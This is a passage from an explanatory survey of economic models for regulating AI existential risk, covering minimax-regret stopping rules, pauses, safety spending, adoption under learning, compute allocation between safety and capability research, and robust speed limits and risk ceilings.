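| 43 (minimax regret) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 140 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 |

A minimax-regret planner stops after about 43 years, when the regrets under the two hazards are equal. An expected-utility planner who considers the hazards equally likely stops after about 34 years. A maxmin planner never starts, because the higher hazard is worse however long development runs, and under it every year of development lowers welfare. The maxmin and minimax-regret answers stay the same if the hazard could be anything from 0.5 to 2 percent, because the extremes still determine the largest regret.

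Continuing development for 43 years carries a 19 percent chance of extinction if the hazard is low and a 58 percent chance if it is high, so it is not a cautious compromise. The planner accepts this risk because consumption rises more than seventyfold, and logarithmic utility gives that gain great weight.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, welfare is e^(−hT) × (7 − e^(−0.1T)), and all the positive answers become much smaller.

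| | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 0.5% | 140 years | 11 years |
| Hazard known to be 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 43 years | 3.4 years |
| Expected utility, even odds | 34 years | 2.6 years |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 |

If the planner runs AI for 3.4 years, the chance of extinction is 1.7 percent at the low hazard and 6.6 percent at the high one.

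Switching from minimax regret to even odds shortens the run by about a fifth or a quarter, while switching from logarithmic utility to a relative risk aversion of 2 shortens it by more than nine tenths. Maxmin is the exception, since it gives a run of zero with either kind of utility. The shape of utility matters so much because it determines whether there is a limit to what the planner can gain. If u(c) can't exceed 7 and is 6 today, even infinite wealth is not worth a chance of extinction above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for any risk short of certainty.

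Logarithmic utility also makes the minimax-regret choice very sensitive to the lowest hazard considered. If that hazard is 0.1 percent instead of 0.5, the choice rises from 43 to about 470 years, and extinction is then virtually certain if the true hazard is 2 percent. Giving the two hazards equal probability leads to about 940 years. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the same change raises the minimax-regret choice only from 3.4 to 6.5 years. No economy could grow by 10 percent a year for centuries, so the longer figures are mainly a reason not to use logarithmic utility for this problem.

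### Keeping to the plan

Suppose the growth and the risk arrive year by year, and the planner survives the 43 years. If she applies minimax regret again, she will continue. Stopping is still best if the hazard is 2 percent, but running AI until year 140 is best if it is 0.5 percent, so the date that minimizes her maximum regret again falls in between. If she keeps recalculating, she will go on until close to year 140, and the chance of extinction by then is 94 percent if the hazard is 2 percent.

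The expected-utility planner does not have this problem. Surviving for 34 years lowers her probability that the hazard is high from 50 to about 37 percent, but she still stops, because her original plan already accounted for that update. A government that uses minimax regret in a case like this would have to commit to a stopping date, or treat its whole sequence of future decisions as a single choice.

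### Adding a pause

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk, but he doesn't model this. TomHoulden (2024) models it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*.

The post first allows the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this reduces the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, because stopping AI no longer ends growth and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving anyway.

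It then considers a six-month pause that lowers a 1 percent yearly hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming growth of 30 percent once AI is running. The pause improves welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

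The original results suggested that pausing is seldom worthwhile when the planner can choose the length of the pause. In August 2025, TomHoulden added a correction explaining that the code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the new code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases. The post still contains the original table.

Such a case is easy to find. Suppose relative risk aversion is 2, the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, and each year of pausing lowers the hazard by about 10 percent. With the post's figures for growth and the initial hazard, the best pause lasts roughly 15 years, after which the planner runs AI for about 6 years. The hazard during those 6 years is less than a quarter of what it would have been without the pause. The post assumes the planner knows how fast a pause lowers the hazard, but that rate was the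 main unknown in the earlier examples of pause length.

### Spending on safety instead

Society could also keep developing AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares this spending with what the United States gave up during Covid-19, about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

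In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that, even with no value placed on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

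These figures, from a draft of March 2025, look much too high. GDP per head is about $85,000, so 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Spending that to reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point works out to about $40 million for each life saved, four times the draft's value of a life. The draft appears to compare the value of a life with one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten years count, the main example justifies no spending at all. With a 5 percent risk, one of the survey medians that Jones cites, it justifies about 8 percent of GDP a year. The case for heavy spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than his results suggest.

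The 8.1 percent figure is also limited because it averages what planners would spend if each knew the true figures. Someone who doesn't know them may need to spend a different amount. In the example with two hazards and logarithmic utility, a planner who knew the hazard would choose either 140 years or zero. Those choices average 70 years, but the best choice with even odds is 34 years.

### Slower or faster adoption through learning

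Planners who know the probabilities can also have good reason to choose an intermediate pace if they expect to learn more later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that industries can adopt one by one. It improves faster than the old technology but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back. The planner cares only about average output, so the result does not depend on risk aversion.

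In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen, to about 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty. The planner therefore starts with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as her confidence grows.

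In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, from about year 18 to year 9, but delays the last. The delay occurs because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because waiting a few years matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

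In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and so reaches different conclusions from models in which society learns simply by waiting. The main result, which the published version (2025) keeps, is that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption.

In his model, the planner chooses how much AI to adopt now and how much later. The more she adopts now, the more likely she is to find out whether it is harmful. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and the later period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If the planner could learn nothing, she would adopt AI fully when the probability of harm is below 25 percent and otherwise not at all. The table shows what she does if she learns by using it. (The numbers are calculated from his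 assumptions, because the 2024 draft prints one of the formulas with a wrong sign.)

| Probability of harm | Adoption now if she can reverse it | Adoption now if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 35% | 100% | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 |

A decision-maker who maximizes expected utility takes a larger risk when adoption is reversible, because she learns sooner whether the technology is harmful and can stop if it is. When adoption is irreversible, she adopts part of the technology if the probability of harm is between about 15 and 29 percent. Expected utility alone can therefore lead to an intermediate pace.

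Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can survive and respond to. His case for faster adoption doesn't extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The case could still apply to powerful AI if smaller failures gave reliable warning of larger ones.

Testing an algorithm before release lets regulators learn about its risks without exposing everyone to them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and first testing it in a restricted setting, where the results determine whether they release or withdraw it. All these models specify how people learn, but other economists look for regulation that works well however firms learn. For extinction risk, the value of testing depends largely on whether a restricted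 test can reveal the danger safely.

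## Dividing a laboratory's compute when safety research may or may not work

A regulator may have to decide how much safety research AI companies should do before anyone knows how well that research works. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this decision by minimax regret, citing Savage and Manski for the rule. Gan asks how an AI laboratory should divide its compute (its chips and the data centers that run them) while AI is taking over AI research. Extra compute for safety has to be taken from serving customers or from the research that makes the laboratory's models more capable.

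### Three uses for the same chips

At full speed, the laboratory in the model uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all of the laboratory's programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

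The pace of capability research grows with the square root of the compute spent on it, and by the end of the takeoff period the models do research ten times as fast as at the start. If the laboratory halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, the period lasts only 4.1 months longer, because total compute keeps growing.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model:

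hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

As in Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings, state hazard comes from operating a model and step hazard from training a stronger one. If s is the share of compute spent on safety research, knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, the bracket equals 1 and a month of research removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own. It comes, for example, from studying models the laboratory has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

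The regulator wants the lowest probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. The first is a *service budget*, which caps how much customers may lose compared with full-speed development. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The second limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, to reduce the risk that a rival catches up.

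The value of the services also grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, their share i must satisfy 1 − √(i/0.45) = 0.115. This share falls from 45 to about 35 percent, so safety research can rise from 5 to about 15 percent.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan assumes that at full speed there is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He took the number from the AI Futures Project, which used it to illustrate how a legal limit on risk might work. The group said that it was highly uncertain about the risk and that it gave concrete numbers "for the sake of example". In the same example, a limit enforced by outside assessors lowers the probability to about 40 percent.

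Gan uses the 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would achieve the same reduction, which gives the learning rate of 0.086 in the formula. He calls this a modeling choice, and it favors safety research. The AI Futures Project's cap would also give companies reasons to choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any that misbehave. If those measures account for much of the reduction, a month of safety research achieves less than the formula implies.

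Many forecasters think the risk is much lower than 75 percent. Gan also tries 25, 10 and 5 percent. The 25 percent figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The lower figures don't change his conclusion about who should give up compute, because he multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every moment.

### Who should give up the compute

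Slower capability research adds state hazard, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. At the assumed productivity, the second effect is larger. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety research therefore reduces hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from compute that serves customers.

Slower research also delays the end of the takeoff period, after which the laboratory in the model no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from the delay. If they can't use it, for example because the laboratory built the chips for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less. The table, calculated from Gan's figures, shows the effect of one more percentage point of safety compute when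 safety research already has about 15 percent.

| Source of the compute | Reduction in cumulative hazard | Services lost if customers can use freed compute | Services lost if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| Capability research | 0.041 | 2.11% | 1.18% |

For the same loss of services, taking compute from customers reduces hazard more than taking it from research in the first case, and less in the second. The two options reduce hazard equally if customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

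This figure depends on the assumed shares. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at full speed, it should supply the extra safety compute even if customers could use everything it frees. According to Gan, Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year was not for paying customers. He concludes that companies like Anthropic should slow capability research instead of rationing customers further. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

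### Choosing a rule without knowing the technology

So far the regulator has been assumed to know how safety research works. Gan then lists 13 possible "technologies", which are the states in this problem. Each is a different assumption about how productive safety research is, how long its results stay useful and what side effects it has.

The options are constant rules, which fix the three shares for the whole takeoff period. Research gets between 2 and 50 percent and safety between 5 and 70 percent, both in steps of half a percentage point. Customers get the rest, which must be at least 1 percent. This gives 11,804 rules.

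P(d, θ) is the probability of catastrophe under rule d if technology θ is the true one. P*(θ) is the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could achieve with any of the 11,804 rules, while respecting the service budget and the 12-month limit. Regret is the difference between the two, in percentage points, and the regulator has to

choose d to minimize max_θ [ P(d, θ) − P*(θ) ]

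Because she does not know the technology, her rule has to respect both limits in all 13 cases. Gan solves the problem for three service budgets, and separately for when customers can and can't use freed compute.

| Service budget | Can customers use freed compute? | Research | Safety | Customers | Longest delay | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Yes | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | None | 5.90 |
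| 11.5% | No | 41% | 14% | 45% | 1.13 months | 4.86 |
| 34.5% | Yes | 49.5% | 30.5% | 20% | 0.06 months | 6.52 |
| 34.5% | No | 29.5% | 27% | 43.5% | 3.09 months | 7.37 |
| 69.1% | Yes | 36.5% | 41.5% | 22% | 1.81 months | 7.78 |
| 69.1% | No | 21.5% | 41% | 37.5% | 5.06 months | 8.36 |

At the smallest budget, all the extra compute comes from customers if they would be able to use the compute freed when the takeoff period ends, and from capability research if they would not. At the largest budget, capability research loses compute in both cases, because each further cut to customers' compute harms them more than the last.

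A regulator would not know in advance how much freed compute customers could use. Gan leaves this uncertainty out of the list of states, though it matters more than most of what he includes. If customers can't use the compute but still supply all of it, the largest regret rises from 4.86 points to 8.92 at the smallest budget, and from 8.36 to 23.58 at the largest. If research is instead cut to 41 percent when customers could have used the freed compute, they would lose about a fifth of their takeoff-period services, nearly twice what the smallest budget allows.

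### Why most of the regrets are close to zero

The next table gives the results for the 11.5 percent budget. The customer-funded rule allots 50 percent to research, and the slower rule allots 41 percent. "Spillover" means that safety research also makes models more capable, with each unit of safety compute adding as much capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under customer-funded rule | Regret of customer-funded rule | Regret of slower rule |
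|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Quarter productivity | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Half productivity | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 times productivity | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 77.93% | 62.49% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Knowledge partly goes out of date | 87.37% | 77.08% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Safety research gains from growing compute | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
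| Spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 | 4.55 |
| A quarter of the final state hazard continues after takeoff | 95.60% | 84.68% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| All of it continues | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low productivity, outdated knowledge and spillover | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Half productivity, rising, with outdated knowledge | 96.71% | 94.46% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gains from growing compute, with spillover | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 | 4.86 |

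In the ten technologies without spillover, the productivity of safety research changes how dangerous AI is but not how much customers lose under a rule or how long the rule delays progress, so the same rules fit within the budget in all ten. With research at 50 percent, more safety research always lowers the risk, so the regulator does best to use the whole budget on it, however well it works. Learning which of the ten technologies is the true one would not change her decision.

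This also means that using minimax regret makes very little difference to the choice in the customer-funded case. The rule it selects has no regret, to two decimal places, in any of the ten technologies. An expected-utility planner would choose the same rule whatever probabilities she gave those ten. Maxmin also selects this rule from all 13, because its worst outcome is the 99.25 percent risk when all of the final state hazard continues, and no affordable rule has a lower risk in that case.

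If safety research also improves the models, this spillover gives customers better service a little sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose. The model's formulas imply that a regulator who knew about the spillover could devote about 19 percent of compute to safety, instead of 14.5 percent, and stay within the budget. But without spillover, a share of 19 percent would reduce customers' services by about 17 percent, well over the budget. The regret therefore comes from requiring the rule to stay within the budget in every technology. A regulator willing to exceed it in the less favorable cases could reduce her largest regret.

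Gan calculates that a free and perfect test for spillover would reduce the largest regret of the customer-funded rule from 5.90 points to zero, while a test for weak productivity would not reduce it. The regulator might find it hard to detect spillover just by watching how fast models improve, because under the customer-funded rule spillover would end the takeoff period only about six days early.

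Spillover may well be the normal case. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell the two apart. When Gan varied his other assumptions in 12 ways, the regret was at most 1.13 points without spillover and between 7.2 and 10.7 points with it.

Safety research works at least somewhat in all 13 technologies, although someone skeptical of slowing down might expect it not to work at all. Adding a technology where it doesn't work at all would hardly affect the choice. The 75 percent risk at full speed already accounts for the protection that ordinary safety research provides. Without that protection, the risk at full speed would be about 99.6 percent by the same formulas, so the regret could be at most 0.4 percentage points.

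### When lost services are not a regret

In the earlier example about how long to pause, a planner who waited for safety research that didn't work regretted the delay. In Gan's problem, she regrets only a higher probability of catastrophe. If customers give up two months of services and safety research achieves almost nothing, her regret is close to zero, because no other rule within the budget would have lowered the risk much either. For this reason, she always uses the full budget.

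Suppose instead that she counts the lost services as equivalent to v percentage points of catastrophe risk, and chooses between full speed and the customer-funded rule. Without spillover, the rule lowers the risk by between 0.7 points (if all of the final state hazard continues) and 24 points (if safety research gains from growing compute). Her largest regret is v − 0.7 if she adopts the rule and 24 − v if she doesn't. She therefore adopts it if the services are worth less than about 12 points.

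That test is easy to pass. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the 11.5 percent budget equals only 0.37 percent of the services that customers would receive over five years at the usual shares. Few people would accept a 12-point higher chance of losing control of AI to keep those services.

If services were counted this way, the regulator would also have to justify the size of the budget, which Gan sets in advance as a policy choice. The budget's size affects the risk much more than anything the regret calculation decides. With the baseline technology and customers able to use freed compute, the best constant rule leaves a risk of 58 percent at the smallest budget, 41 percent at the middle one and 28 percent at the largest. Even the largest budget is only about 2.2 percent of five years of services.

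### Low regret, high risk and the choice of units

A rule with low regret can still be very dangerous. The customer-funded rule leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe in the baseline and a 97 percent chance if safety research is a quarter as productive, and its regret is zero in both cases. Regret is measured only against the other affordable rules, so it is low when they are all nearly as bad. Gan makes the same point about his results.

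His choice to measure regret in points of probability also matters, because differences in probability shrink as catastrophe becomes nearly certain. He could have used cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The table compares the two units for the three technologies with spillover, under the customer-funded rule. The hazard figures are calculated from his probabilities.

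| Technology | Chance of avoiding catastrophe with the rule | Chance with the best affordable rule | Regret in points | Regret in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from growing compute, with spillover | 63.82% | 69.72% | 5.90 | 0.09 |
| Spillover | 41.32% | 46.76% | 5.44 | 0.12 |
| Low productivity, outdated knowledge and spillover | 1.94% | 2.18% | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The last technology hardly matters when regret is measured in percentage points. Hazard measures the proportional loss in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and on that measure the last technology matters about as much as spillover alone, and more than the technology that determines the largest regret in points. A fall in that chance from 2.18 to 1.94 percent is a loss of about a ninth, and a fall from 46.76 to 41.32 percent is a loss of slightly more than a ninth.

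Percentage points are the better unit for most purposes. If avoiding catastrophe is worth a fixed amount, raising the chance of avoiding it from 2 to 3 percent is worth as much as raising it from 60 to 61 percent. A regulator who uses points therefore gives little weight to the most dangerous technologies, but this is reasonable if no feasible rule would make them much safer.

Measuring regret in hazard has one practical advantage: the choice does not depend on the disputed 75 percent risk at full speed. Lowering that risk to 25 percent multiplies every hazard by the same factor, about 0.21, so the ranking of the rules stays the same. When regret is measured in percentage points, the worst case can change. At 25 percent, the customer-funded rule's regret is about 2.2 points with spillover alone and 1.7 points with spillover and gains from growing compute, the reverse of the order in the table.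 This reversal probably wouldn't change the choice at the smallest budget, where the regulator buys as much safety research as she can. It could change the choice when she is considering cuts to capability research, because those cuts help less when safety research is unproductive.

### The options that are missing

None of the 11,804 rules is a full pause, because research always gets at least 2 percent of compute and the laboratory has to finish the takeoff period. The 12-month limit on delay also excludes every constant research share below about 7.7 percent. This would exclude even the AI Futures Project's example of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for research. The takeoff period would then last about 33 months, three more than the limit allows.

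A temporary pause is missing too, because the shares can't change over time. Gan fitted his model, though, so that a one-year pause at the start, with no growth in compute, would lower the risk to 40 percent, compared with 58 percent under the customer-funded rule. None of the three service budgets would allow a one-year pause, even if compute kept growing during it. In that case, by the model's formulas, the takeoff period would end about five months late. Customers who kept their usual share until then would lose about 77 percent of a takeoff period's services if they couldn't use freed compute, and about 127 percent if they could. The results therefore give no reason to think that a regulator using minimax regret would reject a pause, because the constraints exclude it before she compares regrets.

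Constant shares are a poor choice even without a pause. Early safety research protects every later model, and customers lose less from it because compute is still scarce and models are still weak. When Gan lets the shares change at 11 points during the takeoff period, the best plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and then reduces that share. In the baseline this lowers the risk to 51 percent, with the same budget and no cut to capability research. Measured against that plan, the customer-funded rule has a baseline regret of about 7 points instead of zero, which is more than the 5.90 points Gan reports as its largest regret.

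The paper comes closest to a pause in a variant that Gan rejects. In this variant, customers go back to 45 percent of compute after the takeoff period. The best two-stage plan then cuts research to 2 percent halfway through, gives customers 93 percent and finishes 9.6 months late. The risk falls to 38.6 percent within the smallest budget. Gan calls this gain spurious because it comes only from giving customers more compute during the slowdown than after it.

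His objection relies on the assumption that capability research stops being useful once AI surpasses top experts. A laboratory that wanted to go on to superintelligence would keep using compute for research, and its customers might be better served during a slowdown. But the danger would also continue, whereas in most of his calculations it ends with the takeoff period.

Gan lists other simplifications. He models a single laboratory with no aims of its own. The 12-month limit stands in for rivals, who do not react to the rule. Total compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. He also assumes how the hazard is distributed over the takeoff period, placing three quarters of it in the second half of capability development.

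Enforcement would require information that laboratories mostly don't collect. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate relied on approximate labels for a single week. He adds that the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

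The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and there don't seem to be any published responses or revisions yet. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all the output. Several of the numbers, including the count of 11,804 rules and the 58 percent risk in the baseline, are easy to recalculate from the published formulas and come out the same. The assumptions are less certain, especially the two probabilities that the AI Futures Project offered as an example.

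## Speed limits, risk ceilings and deadlines that hold in the worst case

In Gan's study of compute, the regulator had to keep lost services and delays within fixed limits under every technology before comparing regrets. Some economists make such limits the whole aim. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, or one that meets a stated standard whatever the facts turn out to be, rather than asking how far a rule might fall short of the best choice in hindsight.

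### A quota that works however the company learns

A regulator usually knows less about a new technology than the company developing it, and may not even know what the company could find out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study how to regulate such a company in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The company then learns more in private as it develops the technology. It can stop at any level but can't undo what it has built. It wants to go further than the regulator would with the same information, for instance because it doesn't bear all of the harm.

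The regulator can make the company's tax depend on how far it goes. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each possible tax by how it does under the way of learning that would be worst for the regulator, then look for the tax that does best on that test. They arrive at a fixed fee to start, no further charge up to a quota, and a ban beyond it.

The company pays nothing extra to develop below the quota, so it stops early only if it has become pessimistic. Since the company is keener on development than the regulator, the regulator would then want to stop too. The fee is the most the company would pay if it expected to learn nothing, and the chance of learning something can only make it more willing to pay. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the company is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

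Weak optimism is likely when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, because every month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the company might stay just confident enough to continue all the way, in which case there is no limit to how badly the regulator could do.

For example, suppose developing AI to level x brings a gain of 10x if it is safe and a loss of 40x² if it is dangerous, the same squared loss as in the earlier examples of danger and pace. The probability of danger is 20 percent, and the company bears only half of the loss. Society's expected welfare is then 8x − 8x², which is highest at 0.5, while the company's is 8x − 4x², which is highest at 1. If the company reaches 0.8 without an accident and now puts the danger at 15 percent, it will continue to 1, although the best level for society at that probability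 is only about 0.71.

The paper's formula sets the quota where the sum of the two payoffs is highest, which is 0.67 in this example, with a fee of about 3.6. This quota is higher than the level that is best for society because the paper counts the fee as a gain for the regulator. Raising money seems a poor reason to allow more of a technology that might kill people, and if the regulator doesn't care about the revenue, the quota is 0.5.

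### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator can also learn, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires taking the technology further, from learning by waiting, which only takes time. Learning by doing may mean building something dangerous that nobody can undo, but waiting delays the benefits.

Suppose the payoffs in the last example arrive once in each of two periods, and that the two periods count equally. The table shows how far a regulator would let development go, depending on how she learns whether AI is dangerous.

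| How the regulator learns | Limit at first | Limit if AI proves safe | Limit if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing | 0.50 | – | – |
| By waiting until the second period | 0.25 | 1, from the second period | 0.25 |
| By letting development reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 1, at once | 0.40 |

If she can learn the truth by waiting, she starts at half the level she would otherwise choose, because whatever the company builds in the first period remains in the second. If she can learn it only through development, she lets the company go as far as 0.4 immediately.

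This is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far development may go by each date, which the regulator changes as she learns. She sets it at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, and charges the company nothing for development below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever else the company may learn and however strongly it favors development. If the company goes slower than the limit, society is at least as well off as if the company had reached it. The proof assumes that the company's share of any harm is no larger than its share of any gain, which is plausible for most AI developers.

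The limit also suits a regulator who can't commit in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if she never has a clearly better replacement for it. A clearly better policy would do at least as well for every way the company might learn and every preference it might have, and strictly better for some. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust to the company's learning and preferences. Other robust policies have the same cap but may reward the company for getting closer to it. The regulator would later want to remove that reward, because without it the company stops sooner after bad news.

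In both papers, the regulator plans for the worst case in what the company learns, and in the later paper also in what the company wants. She uses a probability, not the worst case, for whether the technology is harmful, so the guarantee is an average over safe and dangerous technologies. In the example, a cap of 0.5 still means a loss of 10 if AI is dangerous. If she applied maxmin to the danger as well, she would allow no development at all.

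So Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit still depends on an estimate of the risk. With these payoffs and no learning by the regulator, the limit is 1 if the probability of danger is below about 11 percent and 0.19 if it is 40 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in their 2024 paper that forecasters' estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the same payoffs, minimax regret sets the pace at 0.39 without using any probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit would be the same if the probability of danger were about 24 percent.

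A speed limit can also give safety research more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive limit is still best when a harmful technology can become safe over time, at a rate that is slower for more advanced technology. But the regulator then has to know that rate, and uncertainty about it is the main difficulty in deciding how long to pause.

### Promising both safety and speed

Gan's paper on risk ceilings and deadlines treats that rate as the main unknown. A regulator makes two promises about the period when AI takes over AI research. The first is a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the hazard of losing control of AI for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The second is a deadline, the 12-month limit on delay from Gan's study of compute. She wants one rule that keeps both promises for every value of safety productivity she can't rule out.

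Gan measures productivity relative to the fitted learning rate of 0.086 from the same study. He then calculates the lowest productivity at which both promises can be kept.

Without any protection from safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57. If a laboratory spent all its compute on safety, it would learn about 2.74 times as fast as usual, and at the fitted productivity each halving would take

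ln 2 / (0.086 × 2.74) ≈ 2.9 months

At the fitted productivity, the 5.8 halvings would take about 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value, the promises can't all be kept. Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order can't change this.

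A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough either, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the models and ignores the step hazard of training them. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would definitely work. For the first year, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research. Its total compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path, one year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research until the final model is ready. Under this policy, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Nobody knows whether any rule would let it keep them if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

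At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, which Gan compares with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit, because the 75 percent applies at the fitted productivity. At 0.69, the model's formulas give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed. The laboratory doesn't serve customers until month 30, so they lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of those they would have received over five years.

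The regulator can choose a cheaper version if she has better evidence that safety research works.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost | Risk at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
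| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |

The ceiling alone allows much more risk than these results suggest. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risks in the table are lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

The minimum productivity of 0.57 also depends on where the regulator sets the ceiling. Gan chose a ceiling that would use up exactly a year of delay at the fitted productivity. With the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1 percent per company per month, the minimum rises to about 0.64. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum would fall to about 0.21. Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, which is why he reports that a lower risk leaves his thresholds unchanged.

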